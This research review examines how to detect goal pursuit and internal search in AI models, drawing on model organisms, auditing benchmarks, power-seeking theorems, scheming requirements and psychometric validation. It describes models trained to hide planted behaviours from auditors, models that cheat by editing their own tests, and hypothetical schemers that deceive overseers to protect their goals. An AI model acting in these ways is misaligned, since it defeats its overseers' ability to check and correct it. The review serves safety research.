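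To check the method, the researchers made three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They instructed the model to serve the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and kept the runs in which it did. They then had it rewrite its reasoning to make pleasing that party seem like its own aim, and trained a fresh copy on the edited runs. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three organisms. For instance, when the grader and users disagreed about one style, the organism trained to please the grader showed a gap of 81 percentage points in the grader's favour.

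The organism trained to please users gave the weakest result, favouring the grader slightly over users on average across the other three sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the organism itself, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, separate checks showed that the organism had learned its aim less robustly than the others, and training had at least moved it towards users. Their explanation is plausible, but the case shows a weakness of using trained language models as a standard. When a model's label and its reading disagree, either could be wrong, and researchers can't find out which by inspecting a program, as they can with a planted planner.

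The researchers then measured four snapshots of o3, fine-tuning 36 copies of each, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, leadership and EU law (a control expected to matter little). The gaps among those three parties changed little, so the later snapshots had not just become more responsive to documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks and the promise task, but mixed on two of the other sets.

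They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests that checked their code. In Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour for one style choice was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. In its version of Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2. Redwood already had the impression that reward-seeking was stronger in its gpt-oss-120b model. A single habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, could explain cheating, but it would not lead a model to follow the grader's preference in quotation marks. The larger gaps therefore suggest that these models had learned something more general.

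### Why the belief test covers search and heuristics

Three models might write code with double quotation marks for different reasons. The first drafts two versions of each program, predicts the grader's score for both, and submits the better one. The second has a rule to use whatever style graders are known to like. The third uses double quotation marks because training rewarded them. If the models come to believe that the grader now prefers single quotation marks, the first two switch and the third does not. The first two can therefore get the same high score, although only the first searches, while the third scores zero.

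The test distinguishes behaviour that depends on a belief from behaviour that does not. This is a form of retargetability in which researchers change a belief. It comes closer to graded goal-directedness than a search detector does, but it gives no credit for rewards earned through fixed habits. A model with enough of these habits might dependably earn high rewards on thousands of tasks until the grader changed, and it would still score zero. Højmark and colleagues exclude such a model deliberately.

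A score of zero on a new model is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that it didn't learn what the documents were meant to teach. The researchers revised their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and the models sometimes failed to recall what they had learned during tasks. Højmark and colleagues also worry that their organisms, which they made with relatively little fine-tuning, learned surface patterns instead of deep preferences.

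### The same trait planted in different ways

Researchers can plant the same trait by several methods, and the choice makes a large difference to auditors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, from flattery to a secret preference for Russia's interests, in four ways each. The models learned the behaviour from either documents describing it or example conversations, and were then trained not to confess using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or KTO, which also penalizes confessions. An AI agent investigated each of the 56 models with various tools and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

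Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of its investigations of models trained on documents and SFT, but in only 22.2% of its investigations of models trained on conversations and KTO. Tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate on the first kind from 40.2%, with conversation alone, to 46.9%. On both kinds of KTO-trained model, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. If the researchers had used only the easiest models, they would have concluded that these tools help.

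These differences might have arisen because some methods planted the behaviour more strongly. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to keep the strength constant. They planted three harmless quirks in small language models: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They used seven training methods for each quirk, and adjusted the training until nearly all versions showed the quirk at a rate within six percentage points of a reference version. Six methods trained a finished model further. The seventh introduced the quirk during an earlier stage of the original training, which was possible because one of the base models, OLMo2-1B, has published training data.

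One of the tools they tested was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It revealed the quirk much more often in some versions than in others, although the versions behaved almost alike. No ranking of the training methods held for every quirk, tool and base model, but the versions with the quirk worked into their original training were usually among the hardest to read. Changing the source of the training data also changed the results. Shuffling the data made little difference, although the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk, which was hard to read anyway.

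The largest drop came from distillation, in which a fresh model (the student) learns from the responses of another (the teacher). Szablewski and colleagues gave each student a different base model from its teacher and matched how often the two showed the quirk. The oracle was right 41.1% of the time on models trained directly, but 16.3% on students and 5.6% on the subset of students with DPO-trained teachers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the texts used to plant a quirk have an unnatural style that leaves a recognizable trace. A student would lack this trace because it learns only from its teacher's ordinary-looking responses.

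If that is right, a detector may respond to the method of planting instead of the trait. Suppose a team trains 100 models to pursue an objective by fine-tuning them on invented documents, and compares them with 100 untouched models. A detector that detects only the trace left by the invented documents will classify all 200 correctly. But it will miss a model that acquired the same objective through ordinary training, and will flag a harmless model fine-tuned on invented documents about gardening. The team can't discover this from the detector's accuracy, because the objective and the trace always occur together in its 200 models. Xu and Rivera's language-model classifier probably had a similar flaw, since it seems to have picked up on how much of the text had counted towards the loss.

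The quirks in this experiment are heuristics, since a model that mentions submarines reacts to a subject without pursuing an outcome. The models also have only about a billion parameters, and a complex objective in a larger model might be easier or harder to find. But size alone doesn't remove the dependence on training method, because results for the 70-billion-parameter models in AuditBench varied just as widely.

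The tools also did best when they could compare a model's activations with those of the model it came from. When a trait is planted, that earlier model is an ideal comparison because it is nearly the same model without the trait. A network that acquires a goal gradually during its main training may have no such counterpart.

### What makes a model organism valid?

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose three criteria for a model organism. It must show the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and not when it is absent. It must keep the general abilities of the model it came from. Its outputs must also look natural, which Wang and colleagues check in two ways. A judge tries to tell the organism's reasoning on mathematics problems from the original model's, and should do no better than chance. They also compare the two models' activations on unrelated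 text and check whether the differences show signs of the planted behaviour.

Researchers have often checked only whether the planted behaviour is present. Two of the cake-baking organisms each showed their false beliefs about 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other kept repeating itself. Another collection contains models trained to follow a hidden rule and answer only yes or no. When an auditor asked one of these models to explain its answer, it gave no reasons. This makes the rule harder to find, but only because the training damaged the model's ability to explain anything.

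Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over SFT because it did less damage of this kind. They advise against mixing in unrelated chat data, which others had suggested as a way to hide the traces of planting, because it changed the style of the models' reasoning. They also suggest averaging the organism's weights with those of the original model:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained

Setting q = 1 gives the fully trained organism, and q = 0 gives the original model. One organism, trained to favour aggressive treatment for young patients, did so as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1. The behaviour became too rare only at q = 0.6 and below, while the other criteria improved as q fell.

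A more natural organism is sometimes easier to read. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the Lottery's models with the logit lens, which shows the words a network would produce if its computation stopped at an intermediate layer. The lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. In their own medical organisms, a planted racial bias was easier to read in models that had kept more medical accuracy, but a planted gender bias was harder to read in models that had kept more of their chat quality. These are only correlations, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, but they suggest that damage from training can distort a detector's results in either direction.

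Wang and colleagues judge naturalness by resemblance to the original model. This makes sense for a planted quirk, since ideally nothing else should change. But a goal that develops during long training may come with many other changes, so a realistic organism might differ greatly from the original model. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* suggests checking instead whether the organism acquired its trait in a way that the target model plausibly could. If it did, the two are more likely to represent the trait similarly. Redwood's cheating models do well by this standard because they learned to cheat when training rewarded it.

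A model that only mentions submarines could still pass all these checks, because none of them requires a goal. To serve as a standard for graded goal-directedness, an organism would also have to pursue its outcome in ways it never practised, and change its behaviour when its beliefs about how to reach that outcome change. The Haiku model has done both to some extent. But it learned its objective from documents that stated it explicitly, so a detector that succeeds on it may be picking up only traces of those documents.

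## Which property makes an AI system dangerous, and would a search detector catch it?

A search detector would be useful for safety even if it missed most goal pursuit, as long as it caught the kinds that do serious harm. People who argue that trained AI systems could be dangerous usually have one of three dangers in mind: that a system will competently pursue an unintended goal in new conditions, seek power, or scheme, which means strategically deceiving its overseers to protect a goal. Each danger requires the system to have different properties, so a detector might work well for one and badly for another.

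### An unintended goal in new conditions

In Hubinger's larger maze, with the green arrow in the middle, an agent may get lost, or it may navigate skillfully to the arrow instead of the exit. Hubinger says on AXRP that the second failure is the one that worries him, because the agent is still competent but pursues the wrong objective.

Continuing to train the agent after deployment doesn't remove the problem, because the agent acts in each new situation before training can correct its behavior. Hubinger is therefore most concerned about mistakes so bad that correction comes too late. He takes an example from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Suppose society has put AI models in charge of many jobs, and one model begins to pursue the wrong thing. The other models then face a situation unlike any they trained on, some of them go wrong too, and the failures spread.

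This danger requires graded goal-directedness towards an unintended outcome, but it doesn't require search. Barnett's three-rule lunar lander would meet this requirement without search, and in Christiano's example each model only needs to be good at its own job. Search isn't sufficient either, because a system may search for exactly what its trainers intended, or search so badly outside its training conditions that it achieves nothing. Finding search is some evidence that a system will stay competent in new conditions, since search tends to generalize, but it is no evidence that the system's goal is wrong.

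AI systems without any stable goal can also do great damage through scattered mistakes, and Hägele and colleagues doubt that scale alone will eliminate these mistakes. No goal detector could be expected to find this problem.

### Power-seeking

In the mathematical work on power-seeking, a policy seeks power if it moves towards states from which an agent could still achieve many goals. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in certain environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that does this. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the policies don't have to be optimal.

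The video game Pac-Man illustrates the argument. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest utility in only two of the six possible orders, so an agent that picks the outcome with the highest utility survives in the other four.

To generalize this, let A be a small set of outcomes (death) and B a larger one (the two fruits). The way the agent decides depends on some setting θ, such as a utility function, and f(A | θ) is the probability that it brings about an outcome in A. The decision procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a reshuffling φ of the settings such that, for every θ,

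f(A | θ) > f(B | θ) implies f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ)

The same reshuffling turns every setting that favours death (A) into one that favours survival (B). Different settings stay different when reshuffled, so at least as many settings favour B as favour A. If there are n such reshufflings and their results never overlap, at least n times as many settings favour B. Pac-Man has two, because we can swap death's utility with the cherry's or with the apple's, which gives the ratio of four to two.

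The proof doesn't depend on how the agent decides. Turner and Tadepalli note that an agent qualifies even if it ignores utility and picks one of the three outcomes at random. An agent also qualifies if it receives a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. A "stubborn" agent that always chooses death doesn't qualify, because changing its settings never changes its choice.

It does matter whether a change of setting redirects the agent's actions or their outcomes. Suppose that four of the player's five possible actions at the start of the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge would be fatal. An agent that takes whichever action has the highest reward then dies under four-fifths of the ways to assign rewards to the actions. But if the reward depends on what is on the screen 1,000 steps later, and the agent can reach whichever screen has the highest reward, it will survive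 under most reward functions. It will usually leave the first room too, because far more screens are possible outside it. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents less concerning if a change of setting redirects only their actions.

Changing the reward can redirect outcomes only if the training algorithm is competent enough. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of reward can send its agents elsewhere. A better algorithm might train an agent that stays for the key in the first room when keys are worth more than swords, and fetches a sword from another room when swords are worth more. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, and that most reward functions will eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world.

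Retargetability here is a property of the training process, which takes a reward function and produces a policy, not of a single trained network like the maze-solving mouse's. A retargetable training process may produce a policy that is just a table of moves. If those moves lead out of the first room, the policy seeks power by the mathematical definition, even though it does no explicit search. Search doesn't guarantee power-seeking either, since a planner that valued death most would search for a route to the ghost and take it. At most, search is evidence that an agent could carry out the long sequences of actions needed to gain power in the real world.

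The theorem also can't show that any particular network seeks power. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, "tends to" describes the range of possible objectives, not any fixed agent. Developers don't pick reward functions by reshuffling them, and if they chose one of the two settings in which Pac-Man dies, the other four would be irrelevant. Turner and Tadepalli add that a network may not pursue the reward it was trained on. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the theorems nor the leading informal argument establishes a claim strong enough to support the case that power-seeking AI is an existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic, but argues that such results are more likely to predict agents' behavior when the agents could gain absolute or near-absolute power.

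### Scheming

Suppose Hubinger's maze agent wants to reach green arrows but understands that training will change it unless it goes to the exit. It might go to the exit for now, then head for arrows once nobody can correct it. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) lists three requirements for such a model. It must understand that it is in training and know what training rewards. It must care about what happens after the episode, the period whose outcomes training can reward or penalize. And it must seek reward during the episode because it expects this to give it, or other AIs, more power later.

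Carlsmith also distinguishes two kinds of goal-directedness that such a model could have, clean and messy. A clean system has a "goal slot" and a separate engine for pursuing whatever is in the slot. The engine includes the system's world knowledge and its ability to reason about means and ends. In a messy system, goal pursuit emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that become active in particular situations, and it is hard to tell which parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills. The distinction is a matter of degree, and Carlsmith suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. They can work out how to do a task they have never done before, but they also take a cookie because they walked past the jar.

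Planted optimizers are usually cleaner than the messy systems shard theory describes. The training pressures that favour search or fixed rules also affect how messy a trained system becomes. For example, a bond trader with good instincts will often do better than one who reasons about every trade, although those instincts might fail with cryptocurrency. Carlsmith thinks that even somewhat superhuman AI systems will plausibly stay partly messy. Messiness wouldn't make them safe, because people are messy too and can still seek power.

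Carlsmith tentatively suggests that scheming may need cleaner goal-directedness than good performance does. A chatbot could earn much of its reward through well-tuned habits. To be a schemer, it would have to behave well because it calculated that doing so serves its power, and be ready to abandon those habits when that was no longer true. Carlsmith also thinks that confusion about goal-directedness is one of the most likely ways in which thinking about AI alignment as a whole could be misguided.

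A bundle of drives could supply some of what a schemer needs. Awareness of being tested depends mainly on knowledge, and an AI assistant needs much of that knowledge for ordinary work, such as what it can do and whom it is dealing with. A heuristic alone could make a model behave well whenever a prompt looks like a test. But it would probably fail on unfamiliar tests, which a model that reasoned about why someone would set up a situation might recognize.

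A model may also have long-term goals. If it has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem, it may still care whether the problem gets solved after that. Training discourages this to some extent, since the model earns no reward for spending its five minutes urging the world to solve the problem within a century. Developers can offer the model a choice between a few gold coins now and more later, and penalize it for waiting. But if the model already knows it is in training, it may take the coins now to prevent training from changing its long-term goal.

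A bundle of drives less easily produces a goal that persists across contexts. The mouse's drive towards cheese seems to affect it mainly at close range, so it couldn't make the mouse behave well on the other side of the maze to get cheese next week. A schemer's goal has to influence its behaviour in thousands of tasks unrelated to it. This could happen if one drive were active almost everywhere, or if the model reflected on its drives and organized them. For example, a model with various vague inclinations towards gold coins might conclude that it really wants as many as possible over all time. Some people have come to care about the distant future in a similar way, but Carlsmith doubts that they are a good guide to what AI systems will do.

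To decide to scheme, a model has to compare the consequences of behaving well for now with those of pursuing its goal openly. Heuristics alone couldn't make that comparison, which is explicit search even if it involves only two plans. So search is close to necessary for scheming, but it isn't sufficient, because most planning involves no deception.

Even so, a detector could easily miss it, because the comparison might be rare or take place in the model's written reasoning. Carlsmith imagines a model in which one long-term drive among many starts to motivate a little scheming, and training then strengthens that part of the model because it earns reward. At first, a detector would have only a small part of the network to find.

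A messy schemer, a model whose values and skills are mixed together, might be easier to catch through its work because it may do worse at tasks it performs only as a means to something else. Carlsmith compares two workers on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and took the job to earn money for animal charities, while Fred enjoys the tasks themselves. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion gets in the way however hard he tries.

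### Is search or long-range planning the right target?

*Searching for Searching for Search* argues that search in particular is worth looking for because it generalizes and can find extreme policies that a model never showed in training. If researchers proved that a model doesn't search, they could expect it to generalize less well, which might make deception less likely. If they found a general search, they could treat it as a warning that the risk is real and test the model further. But the post also argues that if search is important to identify, so is a control process that imitates it.

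Others think the target should be long-range planning in any form. The training-programme participants who expected networks to contain fragments of search noted that, on a loose definition, even a simple statistical regression searches. They preferred to ask whether a system can make long-term plans that would end in catastrophe. They described systems ranging from a language model that reasons step by step, to one that also stores its plans in memory, to one that simulates how large numbers of people would react to a political event and chooses the action with the best outcome. The last searches explicitly, so people on both sides would count it as dangerous, but they disagree about systems that plan without a clear-cut search.

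Search probably matters more when a system can't recover from its mistakes. If a plan has twenty steps and a system's heuristics pick the right action 90% of the time at each step, the system will get all twenty right only about 12% of the time. It may still succeed if it can try again after a mistake, as a thermostat does by repeatedly correcting the temperature. But if overseers will shut it down at the first suspicious action, it has a strong reason to test its plan internally before acting. Search is therefore more likely in a system that conspires against its overseers than in one that does an ordinary job with the wrong goal.

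### What a clean result shows

How much a clean result from a search detector should reassure us about a new network depends largely on what share of dangerous networks search. Nobody has measured these rates, so the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose 10% of networks are dangerous, and the detector flags 95% of networks that search in the planted way and 5% of networks that don't search. Assume for now that no safe network searches. Out of 10,000 networks, 9,000 are safe, and 8,550 of those get a clean result.

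If all 1,000 dangerous networks search, the detector misses 50 of them. A network with a clean result then has a 50 / (50 + 8,550), or about 0.6%, chance of being dangerous. If only 30% of the dangerous networks search, the detector misses 15 of the 300 that do and 665 of the 700 that don't. The chance that a network with a clean result is dangerous is then 680 / (680 + 8,550), or about 7.4%, which is not much lower than the 10% the team started with.

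In general, if a share s of dangerous networks search, the risk after a clean result is

0.1 × (0.95 − 0.9s) / [0.1 × (0.95 − 0.9s) + 0.855]

The 7.4% would fall below 1% only if about 96% of dangerous networks searched. Improving the detector until it caught every planted searcher would lower the figure only to 7.2%, because nearly all the networks it now misses don't search.

Positive results are also hard to interpret, because safe networks may search too. A delivery robot might compare routes to find the shortest, and this harmless routine would trigger the detector. Suppose 40% of safe networks contain something similar:

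| Which networks search | Risk after a clean result | Risk after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous ones, no safe ones | 0.6% | 68% |
| 30% of dangerous ones, no safe ones | 7.4% | 42% |
| All dangerous ones, 40% of safe ones | 0.9% | 20% |
| 30% of dangerous ones, 40% of safe ones | 11.4% | 8% |

In the last row, safe networks search more often than dangerous ones, so a positive result slightly lowers the probability that a network is dangerous, and a negative result slightly raises it. The detector is still exactly as good at detecting search as before.

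These percentages depend on the kind of danger. For scheming, s may be close to 1, so a clean result could be valuable if the schemer's search were one the detector could pick up. But the 95% hit rate comes from planted networks, and it could be much lower for a search that is rare or takes an unfamiliar form. For unintended goals in ordinary jobs, s may be much lower, so even a perfect search detector would leave most of the risk in place.

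### A predictor without goals

Some researchers hope to avoid these dangers by building AI systems with no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not act. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

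A search detector couldn't settle whether such a system has goals. Bengio and colleagues describe generating an explanation as an optimization problem, like planning, because there are a vast number of possible explanations and most are poor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design further. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that bear on a question, such as the steps of a proof, and the network, called the Predictor, estimates how likely they are to be true. The answer is an average over these proposals, so the system doesn't pick the best one as explicit search would. But a detector that looks for candidates and scores might well flag it. That flag would not be evidence that the system has goals, because the candidates are explanations rather than courses of action.

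Finding no search in the Predictor also wouldn't show that it has no goals. A network trained on human writing might learn to give the answers people like to hear, which would steer them without search. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by rewriting most sources in the training data as records that someone made a claim. The Predictor must then estimate separately whether the claim is true.

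Their case that the Predictor is safe depends on how it is trained. In the 2026 version, no part of training may reward or select a Predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. Developers can't even choose between two versions by checking which did better after deployment. Bengio and colleagues then argue that serious harm would require many errors that fit together. Suppose a harmful plan could pass the guardrail only if the Predictor badly underestimated the danger of ten separate steps. If it made such an error 5% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all ten wrong about once in ten trillion attempts. The paper's formal result is

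P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks, before training, in any group with similar prediction error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

But the errors may not be independent. A Predictor with a goal of its own could get all ten steps wrong for the same reason. If training favours compact search procedures, as Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019, it might also make such Predictors more common, and C would be large. Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors doesn't matter, because the harmful pattern is rare whether or not search produces it. They add that a hidden optimizer would either show up in the system's explanations or make coordinated errors that training penalizes. They concede that some of a network's beliefs may be impossible to put into words and so might never appear in its explanations.

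Their argument that C is small is plausible but not proven, and they suggest a way to check it. Researchers could compare networks with similar prediction error and see whether anything that influences training, such as gradient size, predicts which networks score as dangerous on some substitute measure. If so, C could be large. This test would be more relevant to their argument than a search detector, since it doesn't assume that dangerous networks search.

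A Predictor with no goals could still become part of a system that has them. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal and telling it what happened after each action. A detector that examined only the network's weights would miss the change.

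## How could one test whether the two measures track the same thing?

Researchers could measure search and goal pursuit in a few hundred trained networks to see how often they go together, if they had a trusted measure of each. But they know the correct scores only for planted networks. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence and anxiety, and since the 1950s they have developed ways to check a test without knowing the correct scores.

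### Checking a test without an answer key

An employer can check an aptitude test by comparing people's scores with how well they later do the job. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) considered how to check a test when no such standard exists. They proposed writing down a theory of the property being measured, including what it should and should not correlate with, and then testing the theory's predictions. They called the system of laws that makes up such a theory a nomological network.

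In one of their examples, scores on an imaginary test correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense they are, and with an established anxiety scale. The scores barely correlate with social class or career plans, so the test probably doesn't measure academic ambition. Each result alone has several explanations, but a tendency to become anxious explains them all.

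A theory can also show that two different procedures measure the same thing. Physicists use different methods to measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory, and they call both results "temperature" because one theory of heat covers them. Such a theory for search detectors and behavioural measures would have to explain why their scores must agree. Hubinger and colleagues' argument that search becomes worthwhile as the number of situations grows is a start, but it implies only that search and goal-directed behaviour will often occur together.

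People also have to agree on what the theory is about. Cronbach and Meehl describe one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence could convince the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. And if two tests that should agree do not, the low correlation can't show whether the first test, the second test or the theory is wrong. A team with only a detector reading and a behavioural score for each network would have the same problem.

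According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists have followed this advice and quantified how valid their measures are. Schimmack concludes that the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Several traits, each measured in several ways

A test score depends on both the trait and the method used to measure it. Two questionnaires might agree only because some people tend to tick "yes" whatever the question. To separate the two influences, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring each of at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table.

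Data from a 1937 study of animals' drives illustrate what can go wrong. On an activity wheel, which records how much an animal runs, scores for hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as high as the correlation between two runs of the same test (0.83 for hunger and 0.92 for thirst). But hunger on the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger in an obstruction box, where an animal has to get past an obstacle to reach what it wants. A researcher who had only the wheel might have concluded that hunger and thirst are one drive, when the wheel was mostly measuring how much each animal likes to run.

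A test of social intelligence from the 1930s is another example. Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with the matching parts of a mental alertness test, which called on the same kind of skill, at 0.31 to 0.48. Despite the test's title, the data gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. Measures of the same trait by different methods should have a correlation well above zero. That correlation should be higher than any between measures that share neither trait nor method, and higher than those between different traits measured by the same method. The traits should also relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses.

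### The table for search and goal-directedness

A table for the present question needs an internal and a behavioural measure of each property. These are possible choices:

| | From the network's internals | From behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit search | Reading of a search detector | Gain from extra thinking time on hard problems |
| Graded goal-directedness | How often editing the network's record of the target redirects it, across many conditions | Signed MEG, as a share of its maximum, across many environments |

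The four measures give six correlations, of three kinds. The numbers below are invented, to show what each hypothesis predicts:

| Pair of measures | One construct | Two constructs | Scores depend mostly on method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same property, different methods | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Different properties, same method | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Different properties, different methods | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

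If search and goal-directedness are one construct, the detector's reading agrees as well with MEG, a measure of goal-directedness, as with the gain from thinking time, the other measure of search. If they are two constructs, the reading agrees much better with the gain from thinking time. The last column shows a third case, in which measures agree only when they use the same method, as the measures of hunger and thirst did on the wheel. That could happen here if both internal measures responded to how neatly a network organizes its information.

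Noise also lowers correlations, so a team has to measure every network twice to estimate the effect. If the detector's two readings correlate at 0.8 and the two MEG scores at 0.7, the highest correlation to expect between detector and MEG is √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75. An observed correlation of 0.60 would then correspond to a correlation of about 0.80 (0.60 / 0.75) between the underlying properties.

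The fourth requirement, about the pattern among traits, can be tested only with at least three traits. General competence is the obvious one to add, because a network that is good at everything may score high on all four measures. If detector readings agree with general competence as well as they do with the other measure of search, the detector has the same fault as the social intelligence test.

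### Existence and causation

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, object to relying on correlations. On their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. But teaching a child a thousand new words won't change the child's shoe size, so shoe size is not a measure of vocabulary.

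This standard is hard to meet in psychology, because researchers can seldom change a person's intelligence and see what happens to the score. Cronbach and Meehl mention a case that came close. People who had undergone brain operations did worse on a maze test but no worse on ordinary verbal tests, and the maze test's inventor took this as evidence that his test was the better measure of planfulness. The experiment is easy with a network. A team could disable the kernels that extend paths in the Sokoban network and check whether a search detector's reading falls. If the reading stayed the same, the detector would be responding to something other than path extension.

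Graded goal-directedness fits this standard less well, because it summarizes what a system does across many conditions, and a summary of behaviour doesn't cause that behaviour. Someone could reply that a network has a lasting disposition that causes its behaviour in each maze. But a researcher can also avoid the issue by treating the tested mazes as a sample of all the conditions that matter. Cronbach and Meehl call this content validity, and it depends on sampling well, not on finding a hidden cause. A search detector can't be validated this way, because it is supposed to detect a particular computation inside the network.

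### Habits and plans in people

Psychologists have already tested a similar claim about people. They call an action goal-directed if it depends on what the person expects to get and still wants, and habitual if a situation triggers it regardless. In the standard test, called outcome devaluation, an animal learns to work for a food, then eats so much of it that it no longer wants any. If it keeps working for the food, it is acting out of habit.

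A newer test, the two-step task, estimates how far people rely on planning. A player first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to one pair of further symbols 70% of the time and to a second pair 30% of the time, while B does the reverse. The player then chooses from that pair and may win money. Suppose she picks A, lands on the second pair by a rare transition, and wins. If she repeats choices that were followed by a win, she will pick A again. If she plans, she will switch to B, which leads to the second pair more often.

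Researchers had treated the two tests as measures of the same thing, reasoning that planning with a model of the task is goal-directed by definition. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* (Friedel, Koch and colleagues, 2014) reported the first direct comparison. Hungry volunteers learned which symbols brought chocolate milk and which brought tomato juice. They then ate chocolate pudding or tomato soup until they refused more. When they went back to choosing symbols, the researchers delivered neither drink, so nobody could learn from tasting a flavor they were sick of. A goal-directed volunteer would choose the symbols for that flavor less often.

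Volunteers who adjusted more also planned more in the two-step task. The correlation was 0.71 with one way of scoring the planning and 0.50 with another. But only 13 of the 18 volunteers, all men, remained in the comparison. With 13 people, a correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true value from about −0.07 to 0.82.

Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues (2016), in *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions*, compared the two-step task with a different devaluation test in 28 people. Participants learned which button opened each of several boxes to earn points. They were then told that some boxes' contents had become worthless, and the researchers counted how often they still opened those boxes when they had only a second to respond. People who planned more in the two-step task made better use of this information, with a correlation of 0.43, but Sjoerds and colleagues caution that the two tasks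 shared rather little of their variance. Measures that weighed planning against habit in each task were not significantly correlated. Visual memory and similar abilities also seemed to explain part of the agreement.

*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* reports a larger experiment, in which 95 people took a devaluation test at the end of the two-step task itself. People who responded more to the devaluation showed stronger signs of planning. This is clearer evidence of a connection, though the two measures came from one game and so shared much of their method. All the studies suggest a connection, but none shows that one test could replace the other.

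The two-step score also has a problem of its own. It compares how often players repeat their first choice under four conditions:

score = [P(repeat | win, common) − P(repeat | win, rare)] − [P(repeat | loss, common) − P(repeat | loss, rare)]

In the two-step task, a player can get the highest possible score without ever considering where A or B will lead. The player picks A after a win on the first pair or a loss on the second, and picks B after a loss on the first pair or a win on the second. Under these rules, the player always repeats a choice after a win that followed a common transition or a loss that followed a rare one, and otherwise always switches, so the score is (1 − 0) − (0 − 1) = 2. A person could learn these rules by trial and error. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* deals with strategies of this sort, which can pass for planning in the task.

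Changing the game would distinguish a planner from a player who follows the four rules. If the experimenter announced that A and B had swapped destinations, the planner could adjust at once, but the rule-follower would keep making the old choices until new habits formed.

### How AI benchmarks fare

Researchers have begun to check AI benchmarks in the same way. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. They grouped these by what each is supposed to measure and calculated how well the rankings agreed.

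Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated poorly, and many of the correlations for refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection were close to zero or negative. Capability benchmarks with the same label correlated consistently, but most failed the other half of the test, because reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with one another.

The scoring method also mattered. Benchmarks that use another language model to grade free answers tended to rank the models alike, whatever the benchmarks were supposed to measure. In one analysis, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, a shared concept no longer predicted higher agreement.

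They also found that the benchmark BBQ may be wrongly labeled as a test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and models' accuracy on BBQ agreed better with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

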